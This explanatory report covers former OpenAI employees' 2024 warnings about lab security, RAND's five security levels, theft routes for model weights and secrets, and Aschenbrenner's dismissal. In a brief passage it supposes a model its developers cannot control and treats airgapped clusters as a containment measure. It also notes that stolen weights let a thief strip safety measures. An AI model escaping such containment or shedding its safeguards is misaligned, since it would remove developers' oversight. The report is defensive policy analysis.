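# Former OpenAI employees' 2024 warnings about lab security and how policymakers responded

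## What AI labs had to protect in 2024, and who raised the alarm

In 2024 two former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, warned publicly that it could not protect its most valuable technology from theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner made his case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 165-page June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and was most concerned about theft by the Chinese state. William Saunders made a narrower claim that September, under oath, to a US Senate subcommittee. Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's internal safeguards and taken its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Both men had worked on superalignment, OpenAI's name for research into controlling AI systems smarter than people.

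### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A language model such as GPT-4 consists of a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is the fullest public study of how to guard that file. It explains that copying is attractive because a company starting from nothing needs an enormous body of text, its researchers' engineering tricks and thousands of processor-years of computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The study's lead author pointed out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that those sums leave out talent and infrastructure. A thief would therefore probably save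 more.

Someone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to use it. One is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words, though the report mistakenly gives it as the price of a single word. At the correct rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

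The developer also cannot monitor or recall a stolen copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had permanently leaked by early 2024.

Labs also had to protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let them train better models or train them with less computing power. RAND returned to the subject in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which includes new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, and techniques that improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that acquires a year's worth of progress can do with one dollar of computing what used to take almost three.

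A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately. Stealing a method doesn't provide a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Aschenbrenner and Saunders emphasized different sides of this distinction. Saunders used GPT-4 as his example to the Senate, while Aschenbrenner accepted in *Situational Awareness* that the loss of GPT-4's weights would matter little in itself. He worried about the weights of some later, far more powerful model, and about the secrets that labs were already developing.

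The two kinds of property also need different protection. Frontier models run to terabytes, so a large outflow of data should be noticeable. Most people who use a model need its answers and never have to read its weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, restrict access through an interface and limit how fast data leaves. These measures do little to protect ideas. Some of the most valuable methods in the field fit into a few sentences, and experts at a RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give one away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their defence on compartments, in which each group of staff learns only what its own work requires. This burdens a research company more than securing a server does, because researchers make progress partly by sharing what they know.

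### How a thief would get them

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation. RAND lists 38 methods that could contribute to the exfiltration of model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data centre. Three broad routes matter for the events of 2024.

Outside hackers break in through software flaws or stolen credentials, and they can start far from their target. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Intelligence services can carry out more advanced attacks because they collect flaws that even the software's maker does not know about.

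Employees with legitimate access can also steal data or help an outsider steal it, which is known as the insider threat. The familiar motives are money and grievance, but insiders can also be coerced, including by threats against relatives. RAND adds that recruiters can hide that they work for a foreign government. They can pose as campaigners for openness if an employee thinks the company is too secretive, or as people trying to slow AI down if the employee thinks it is moving too fast. Some of the precedents are commercial. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, went to prison for four years for stealing the company's trade secrets before boarding a plane to China.

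Finally, a rival can hire people who know a lab's secrets. This is of limited use for obtaining weights, which nobody can memorise, but it works very well for algorithmic secrets. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's catalogue as a danger specific to know-how, and their experts judged that even the least capable adversaries could use this route. People who change jobs may not realise that something they regard as ordinary skill is their old employer's secret. A company can remind departing employees of their confidentiality agreements, but it has no way to check what they remember.

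The basic defence against the first two routes is access controls, the rules and software that determine which employees can open or copy which files. The standard principle is to give each person only the access their job requires. This is hard to apply in an AI lab because researchers retrain finished models, debug them and study their inner workings (interpretability research). According to RAND, much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its user the full weights. Researchers may also copy weights to another server for an experiment, and the company can lose track of those copies.

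How far to cut access back was one of the sharpest disputes among the experts RAND consulted. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the cost. RAND's own suggestion, for a company that wants protection against insiders, is a set of ceilings:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out.
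- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

For the limited channel, RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte of output per researcher per month. At that rate, a lone thief would need more than 80 years to carry out a one-terabyte model. With fifty accounts, which RAND gives as a possible maximum, the theft would take 20 months, or about two if the weights were compressed tenfold. RAND advises companies to assume at least that much compression. The allowance also conflicts with another of the report's examples, a cap on total output of 1 percent of the weights per year, which a single researcher using the full quota would exceed. The allowance is a sound defense against one disloyal employee, but a company would need the stricter total cap against a group or an outsider who has taken over many accounts.

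### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a given number of people, amount of time and budget, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second factor; a log of who opened the weights |
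| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; security tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that resist copying; background checks on all staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
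| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; supervised access for everyone |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for Saunders's complaint. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could therefore follow good industry practice throughout, hold off most opportunistic hackers, and still have little to stop its own engineers. Aschenbrenner wanted protection against Chinese intelligence services, which requires SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, since some of the equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from the national-security community to get there. The demands on staff keep growing above SL3 because an employee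 may be working for a foreign intelligence service.

These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (according to its breakdown; its conclusion says 31), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard, and does not rate OpenAI or any other company. The levels help describe the kind of failure the two men alleged, but judging whether they were right about OpenAI requires other evidence.

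### Aschenbrenner, Saunders and the events of 2023–24

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to find ways to steer AI systems too advanced for humans to supervise.

Aschenbrenner was one of its younger members. Born in Germany in 2001 or 2002, he graduated from Columbia University at 19, first in his class. He spent most of 2022 working at the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange went bankrupt, and joined OpenAI in 2023. He and colleagues on the team wrote a paper on whether a weak model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of information. He disputes the allegation and says a major reason for his dismissal was a memo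 he had written about the company's security.

Saunders had been at the company longer. He worked there for three years as a Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI's general title for researchers and engineers, and left voluntarily in February 2024. In his testimony, he referred to the Superalignment team as "we" and described its members as working out their methods as they went along. He told the senators that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His concerns included weak security, rushed testing and the treatment of safety research.

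Both men had used OpenAI's systems as researchers, and neither had the job of defending them. They were therefore better placed to report what a researcher could access than to estimate what a foreign intelligence service could do.

The main events ran as follows:

- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returns within days, and three of the four directors who ousted him, Sutskever among them, lose their seats.
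- February 2024: Saunders resigns.
- April 2024: OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team. On 30 May RAND presents its report on weights in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024).
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes his essay. Saunders and other current and former AI company employees sign *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let staff criticise them over risks. Theft is not among the dangers it lists.
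- 4 July 2024: *The New York Times* reports that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, which the company had not made public.
- 17 September 2024: Saunders testifies before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

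## The 2023 breach, the security memo and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

### The breach of early 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its AI technology. *The New York Times* first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, in an article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted in full as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people who knew about the incident told the newspaper anonymously that the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

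The theft therefore involved algorithmic secrets, not weights. The damage to OpenAI is hard to judge because the *Times* gave no example of what the hacker read. A staff forum is a likely place to find methods that can be explained in a few sentences, but much of it may also be routine discussion.

Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and informed the board of directors. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. The newspaper's sources said executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Executives also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state.

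Neither reason is very convincing. Companies report the loss of customer data mainly so that customers can protect themselves, which has no bearing on how much a rival or a foreign government would gain from OpenAI's research. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but they reached that view without going to law enforcement, and a private hacker can sell what he has taken. A better defence is that the technology of the time was not very dangerous in anyone's hands. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival lab Anthropic, told the *Times* in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society, though it might help a bad actor later.

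If the executives were right, the intruder also belonged near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers. The scale grades how well a lab protects its model weights, which this hacker never reached, so the breach doesn't show which level OpenAI met. But it does suggest that someone far less capable than an intelligence service could read what its researchers wrote to each other.

Later coverage added little. Reuters summarised the story the next day and got no immediate reply from OpenAI (Carrier Management, 2024). Most of the details still come from the two anonymous sources, but an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the central facts, telling the *Times* that the company had addressed the incident and informed its board.

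### Aschenbrenner's account

After the breach, according to the same *Times* report, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He had given his account a month before the report in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out with his essay on AI and national security.

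By his account, Aschenbrenner wrote the memo in 2023 and called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had what he calls a major security incident. He did not say what it was, but it prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members.

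Within days, he says, the company's leaders told him they were very unhappy about this. The board had apparently been pressing them about security. Human resources (HR) then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. Aschenbrenner conceded that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic. HR may have had reason to be nervous about the subject. As the *Times* pointed out, federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from jobs because of their nationality, and an HR department could easily hear a warning about Chinese spies as an accusation against Chinese colleagues. That would explain the remark, but the remark still wouldn't be a good answer to a memo about weak security.

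The memo was part of a longer argument about security. Aschenbrenner told Patel that whenever he raised the subject, people at OpenAI said it was their number one priority, but that they did not put it first when basic measures required serious money or trade-offs.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a few months after promoting him. He says the process began with a conversation with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, searched the files and messages from his time at the company, and found what it called a leak.

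The alleged leak was a document of ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner says he spent a day on it a couple of months after the company announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, and shared it with three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

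Aschenbrenner replied that staff at the time often shared safety ideas with outside researchers. He said he had checked the document first and removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for anyone outside the company. He also said the date was not secret, because the Superalignment team had publicly given itself four years.

The last point is a good one and easy to check, since four years from July 2023 is July 2027. But it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a deadline for a research programme is different from a statement that the company is planning for AGI by a certain date. The words about not setting timelines for preparedness may also have been the more sensitive part of the line. Without the document, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's complaint was serious or a pretext.

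OpenAI also made some smaller charges. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He replied that the document was more than six months old by then and that he had shared it openly from his work account. The company also objected to how he had engaged on policy. It cited his conversations with outside researchers, including one at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project, and a private message on the subject to a friendly colleague.

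He was just short of his "cliff", the date when a new employee first owns some of the promised shares. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, but he refused to sign the agreement it required. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left in April 2024, was in a different position. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said he stood to lose equity he had already earned unless he accepted a non-disparagement clause. Aschenbrenner had not yet earned his, and he told Patel that such a condition might be more acceptable in a severance agreement. His refusal is some evidence that he was sincere, since he gave up a lot of money to remain free to speak, but it doesn't help establish what HR said to him.

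### What he claims about the memo, and what OpenAI denies

Aschenbrenner's claim about why he was fired is narrower than many summaries of it. He says OpenAI told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, he clarified, "The warning I'd gotten for the security memo." He later added that the leak allegation was separate and concerned only the document he had sent outside the company. By his account, OpenAI punished him for the alleged leak, and it chose dismissal because he had already received a warning.

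News coverage tended to blur this. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, leaves out the leak, although the article covers it. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025) wrote that Aschenbrenner presented the memo as the real reason for his dismissal. His own wording contributed to this. He called the memo "a major reason" and said OpenAI had told him he would have kept his job without it, but he never claimed it was the only cause.

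The news site The Information first reported the dismissal, citing one person with knowledge of it. It said that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. After the podcast, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider, in a reply that NDTV also carried, that the issues Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. The blogger thezvi missed this reply and wrote, more than a week after the interview, that OpenAI had not responded. In July, Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the *Times* that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said the company disagreed with his descriptions of its security.

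Both accounts could be partly true, because OpenAI was explaining which offence led to the dismissal and Aschenbrenner was explaining why the penalty was so severe. Many employers warn an employee for one offence and dismiss them for the next. Under such a system, an OpenAI spokesperson could truthfully say that he was fired over a leak, and an HR manager could truthfully have told him that with a clean record he would have received only a warning.

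It is less clear why OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner the earlier warning. If it was for telling directors that the company's security was weak, then raising the concern contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI's denial is only technically accurate. OpenAI might reply that it objected to his manner, or to his going over his managers' heads, and not to the concern itself. Patel offered a version of that defence during the interview, but then pointed out that OpenAI's board is supposed to make sure the company follows its mission, so directors had good reason to want the information. The text of the warning would probably settle this, but neither side has quoted it publicly.

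Izmailov's case counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. If he had no earlier warning, a leak alone was enough to get a researcher fired in April 2024, and Aschenbrenner's memo may have mattered less to his dismissal than he believes. But the public reports don't say what OpenAI accused Izmailov of sharing, or whether it had warned him before.

Company politics is a third possible explanation. Aschenbrenner told the *Times* that his dismissal was politically motivated. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. It also noted that the firings were among the first staff changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign the staff letter during that crisis. He thought the directors should probably resign but objected that the letter included no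 demand for an independent board to replace them. He had also annoyed the leadership in other ways, for example by questioning whether OpenAI should build core AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments.

All this looked to thezvi like a search for an excuse to fire a disloyal employee, though he warned that he had only one side of the story. The best evidence for this political reading is the lawyer's questions about loyalty, which an investigation into a leaked document hardly needs. But if OpenAI's managers had wanted Aschenbrenner out since the memo or the November crisis, it is odd that they promoted him a few months before firing him, even with Sutskever's strong support. Thezvi also suspected that OpenAI had timed the dismissal to fall just before the cliff so that it could use the equity as leverage. That is only a guess, and OpenAI did offer Aschenbrenner the shares.

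### Whether the 2023 breach was the incident he meant

The *Times* took the early 2023 breach to be the incident Aschenbrenner alluded to on the podcast. Morris (2024) went further, writing in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, but the dates make this very unlikely.

Bourgeois gave the clearest evidence against it. She described the incident as one OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board" before Aschenbrenner joined the company. No source gives his exact start date, but other evidence supports her. A cliff usually falls on an employee's first anniversary. If his did, and he was just short of it in April 2024, he can't have started much before April 2023. Goldman and Patel both place him on the Superalignment team when it was new, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. He probably arrived in the spring, though,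 because a July start would have left him three months short of the cliff, which doesn't fit "right before" well.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay he posted as leopold (2023) on 29 March 2023, supports the same conclusion. In it, he complained that far too few people were working on controlling advanced AI. He put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people, and the essay reads like the work of an outsider. This is only weak evidence, since an employee might have written about his own company in the same way.

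Aschenbrenner's order of events also makes it hard to identify the breach as the incident he described. He says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident. If he dated the incident from the April 2023 meeting, when staff heard about the breach, he would have had to write the memo in March or early April, as an OpenAI employee. He would then have been at or past a one-year cliff when he was dismissed. The breach could be his incident only if he got the order wrong, and even then OpenAI would have told its board about it before he arrived.

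Patel's transcript of the podcast once had a link at the words "major security incident". According to a footnote now in the transcript, the linked item was "not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote doesn't identify the item or the real incident. The link could have gone to the *Times* story only if someone added it at least a month after the interview came out. The footnote alone therefore doesn't rule out the breach, but it shows there was confusion about which event Aschenbrenner meant.

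Aschenbrenner was most likely talking about a different incident, between the late spring of 2023 and the beginning of 2024. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the *Times* report mentions one. Bourgeois said he had mischaracterised "this incident", meaning the early breach. If he had a later event in mind, her answer did not address his claim. The *Times* was still correct that he sent the memo after the breach, but it was a mistake to treat the breach as the cause. If his order of events is right, he had warned about OpenAI's security before the incident that alarmed him, which makes the memo look more perceptive, but nobody outside the company can check what happened after he sent it.

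### How well the evidence supports each claim

Some parts of the story have good support, and others depend entirely on Aschenbrenner's memory of private conversations.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker read an internal forum in early 2023, and the board knew | Two anonymous sources in the *Times*; OpenAI confirmed the incident and that it told the board | Well documented |
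| Aschenbrenner raised security concerns with the board | His interview; OpenAI's replies in NDTV and the *Times* | Both sides agree |
| A major incident followed the memo by a few weeks | His interview with Patel, and the footnote | His word |
| HR warned him for going to the board, and called his worry racist | His interview | His word |
| He sent a document to three outside researchers | His own admission; OpenAI called it a leak | The sides dispute only whether it was confidential |
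| OpenAI told him that the earlier warning turned a second one into a dismissal | His interview; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it | Disputed |
| He turned down nearly $1 million in equity | His interview | His word |

Aschenbrenner's account may be true even where it depends on his word. It is detailed and includes unflattering details, such as his lack of tact and his failure to remember who had received the document. In statements to Business Insider and the *Times*, OpenAI rejected his conclusion about the dismissal but did not dispute that the HR warning took place. Companies often avoid discussing personnel matters, however, so its silence about the warning is not an admission.

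Aschenbrenner also had something to gain from the story. He was starting an investment firm when he published his essay, and a reputation as the insider who had warned OpenAI about spies could help the firm. According to Goldman, the essay and the fund appeared so quickly that some former colleagues wondered whether he had been preparing them while still at OpenAI.

### What former colleagues said later

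Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had discussed his dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought it was insane. Goldman spoke to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues, investors and others for her October 2025 profile, and found more mixed feelings about him. Many would talk only anonymously, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, praised his readiness to act. Aaronson had proposed a way of marking ChatGPT's output so that people could recognise it as machine-written, but the idea was making no progress until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. Others remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. One researcher who was still at OpenAI in 2025 said Aschenbrenner's willingness to anger senior people had been alarming.

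These memories fit Aschenbrenner's own admission that he had ruffled feathers, and make it more plausible that his manner contributed to the HR warning. None of the former colleagues in Goldman's account describes seeing the memo or the warning, so they can't confirm or refute his claims about either.

The profile also contains a more damaging allegation. Several researchers described a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner supposedly told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) OpenAI had. Two people told Goldman they had overheard the remark. Wang and Aschenbrenner both denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account entirely false. If true, it would suggest that Aschenbrenner could be careless with OpenAI's secrets even though he had warned the company about leaks. It would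 not explain his dismissal, because Goldman reports that the leak OpenAI cited was unrelated to the alleged remark.

In a similar dispute in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). At least some of the material reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which sounds more sensitive than the line OpenAI objected to in Aschenbrenner's document. OpenAI later spoke of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), while the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

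The later case can't show what OpenAI allowed in 2023, when sharing safety ideas with outsiders was normal, according to Aschenbrenner. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said in Nolan's article that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. By that test, Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was the kind of disclosure the law can protect, unlike the document he sent to three outside researchers.

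## The essay that called for locking down the labs

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner put his case about security to the public. *Lock Down the Labs* is a polemic, full of exclamation marks and warnings about the fate of the free world, but its argument rests on five premises:

- AGI could arrive by about 2027, and superintelligence (AI far smarter than any person) soon after it.
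- The first country to have superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage.
- A thief who copies a lab's weights or algorithmic secrets gets most of the benefit of its work at almost no cost.
- The labs cannot stop a capable state from copying either.
- China's leaders will make the theft a top priority once they understand what AGI means.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the labs must improve their security immediately, and that they will eventually need the government to do it properly. Critics have mostly attacked his premises about timing, military advantage and China. They have said much less against his two premises about security, and RAND's judgement that no company could yet reach SL5 supports the one about capable states.

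### Weights later, secrets now

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets and model weights need protection at different times. He writes that the theft of GPT-4 would do little harm, but that stealing the weights of an AGI would be like the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb from Los Alamos. He says labs still have to start preparing, because he expects that protecting weights from states will take years and require new hardware and differently designed data centres.

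Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed that level of protection immediately. Labs were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he called the data wall, and were looking for ways past it. Candidates included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, and synthetic data, which models generate themselves. If AGI was only three or four years away, he reasoned, the labs were probably already inventing the methods that would produce it. He thought a country without those methods could not get past the data wall, however many chips it had.

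He also thought secrecy had only recently become valuable. Labs used to publish their main advances, which is why open-weight models and Chinese models were fairly good. By 2024 the leading labs had stopped, and he expected a few American companies to pull years ahead if they could keep their discoveries secret.

Patel pointed out a weakness in this argument when he interviewed Aschenbrenner. He asked why Chinese researchers couldn't think of the key idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what there is to copy if it depends on a gifted researcher's intuition. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea behind a new method takes moments to explain, but many details have to be right before it works, and running it at full scale takes engineering skill. He expected China to master the engineering unaided. When Patel asked why China couldn't work out the rest too, Aschenbrenner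 said "I don't know" and began talking about the Second World War.

In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually gave in. A few months later Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly and concluded it was useless. German physicists had no American result to check against and chose heavy water instead, a mistake Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project.

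The story shows that one unpublished result can matter a great deal, but secrecy helped only because the Germans had made an error. Patel replied that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, as several did with the light bulb. Aschenbrenner thought even a delay of six months or a year would make a huge difference, because he expected AI to start improving itself.

### The theft he feared most

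Aschenbrenner writes that the scenario that "most keeps me up at night" is the theft of a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. He imagines an American lab training such a model and preparing to run many copies of it. He told Patel that a lab might run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and make a decade of progress in a year, a runaway process that he and others call an intelligence explosion. If China copied the weights just before this began, it could start its own, even if its labs had been far behind. With a third of the computing power, it would still have the equivalent of about 33 million researchers.

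The United States would lose its lead, and with it the time to make the technology safe. Aschenbrenner stresses that a country with a lead of one to two years could pause for six months to research how to control its systems, while a country only one to two months ahead would have to rush, because its rival might be skipping every precaution.

He thinks that if the United States prepared too late, it would have to either go ahead and in effect hand superintelligence to China, or stop to build secure facilities and risk losing its lead.

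Some reasons for protecting weights are unrelated to China. A terrorist group or rogue state with a stolen copy could ignore all the safety measures its developers had added. Aschenbrenner also regards good security as the first defence against a model that its developers can't control, since they could test it on a cluster with no outside connection.

### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods make AI computing more efficient by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. These gains compound to a factor of 100 over four years, so a lab with a four-year lead in methods could get as much from one chip as its rival gets from a hundred.

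He compares this with American export controls, which restrict sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China and, by his account, have raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. By these figures, stealing one year's worth of methods would cancel the controls' effect.

Suppose an American and a Chinese lab have equal budgets. The export controls leave the Chinese lab with a third of the American lab's computing power. If its methods are also four years behind, it can do only a three-hundredth as much useful training as the American lab. If it steals the methods, it can do a third as much.

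The calculation is simple, but several of its inputs are assumptions:

- **The rate of progress.** This has the best support. The estimate RAND cites, of almost threefold a year, comes to a factor of 64 over four years. However, it mostly covers years when labs published much of what they found.
- **The cost of export controls.** Aschenbrenner introduces the threefold figure with "perhaps" and shows no calculation behind it.
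- **No Chinese progress.** The factor of 100 is the gap between the two countries only if Chinese labs discover nothing for four years. If they advanced by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, half the American rate, the gap would be a factor of 10.
- **Easy transfer.** A stolen method has to work on the thief's equipment. Patel pointed out that Chinese labs have different chips because of the export controls, and might have to rewrite what they took.

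Even a factor of 10 is well above three, so the comparison with export controls holds under assumptions much less favourable than Aschenbrenner's. His claim about the data wall is harder to test because he did not yet know which method would get past it.

### How exposed the labs were

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He also said that staff kept material on online services that were easy to hack, talked about their work at San Francisco parties and worked behind windows anyone could look through. He gave no sources for most of this, and his account is best read as testimony from someone who had recently worked at one lab and knew people at others.

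Aschenbrenner's best documented example comes from Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI lab. In 2024 US authorities announced the arrest of a Chinese national named Ding for stealing AI code from the company. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the code into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught Ding only because he made other mistakes, such as founding companies in China.

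Aschenbrenner also criticized Google DeepMind's security using the company's own Frontier Safety Framework, which has security levels from 0 to 4. He says the company admits to being at level 0. In his reading, a lab would need about level 1.5 to defend against cybercriminals or well-funded terrorists, level 3 against a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have even a chance against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. He matched levels to attackers using the correspondence DeepMind claimed between its levels and RAND's five. If the two scales line up step for step, level 0 is RAND's SL1, which should stop only amateurs.

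If the lab with the best security rates itself at the bottom of the scale, the others are presumably no better. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on Aschenbrenner's ranking of the labs, and one company's self-assessment is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

Other evidence in the chapter is weaker. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If Andreessen was right, Aschenbrenner's warning came too late to protect most of the labs' secrets.

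### Ordinary security now, government security later

Aschenbrenner asks for two rounds of security improvements. The first would bring the labs up to the standard of well-run private companies, such as secretive hedge funds, or Google in its handling of customer data. His favourite comparison is with quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. People in the business had told him that they could reveal enough in an hour's conversation with a competitor to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their edge for years.

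He thought labs could do the same because probably only dozens of people at each lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. The lab could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He expected this to be enough against the ordinary economic espionage of 2024, which was the threat that mattered as long as China's leaders were not yet taking AGI very seriously.

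For later, when he expected China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people, his list is much more demanding:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks (airgapped) and the physical protection of a secure military base
- the same protection for the computers that run finished models as for those that train them
- new forms of hardware encryption, and close checks on the whole hardware supply chain
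- all researchers working in a SCIF, a sealed room of the kind officials use for classified material
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- approval from several people before anyone can run any code
- strict limits on outside software
- constant test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence service, or a similar body

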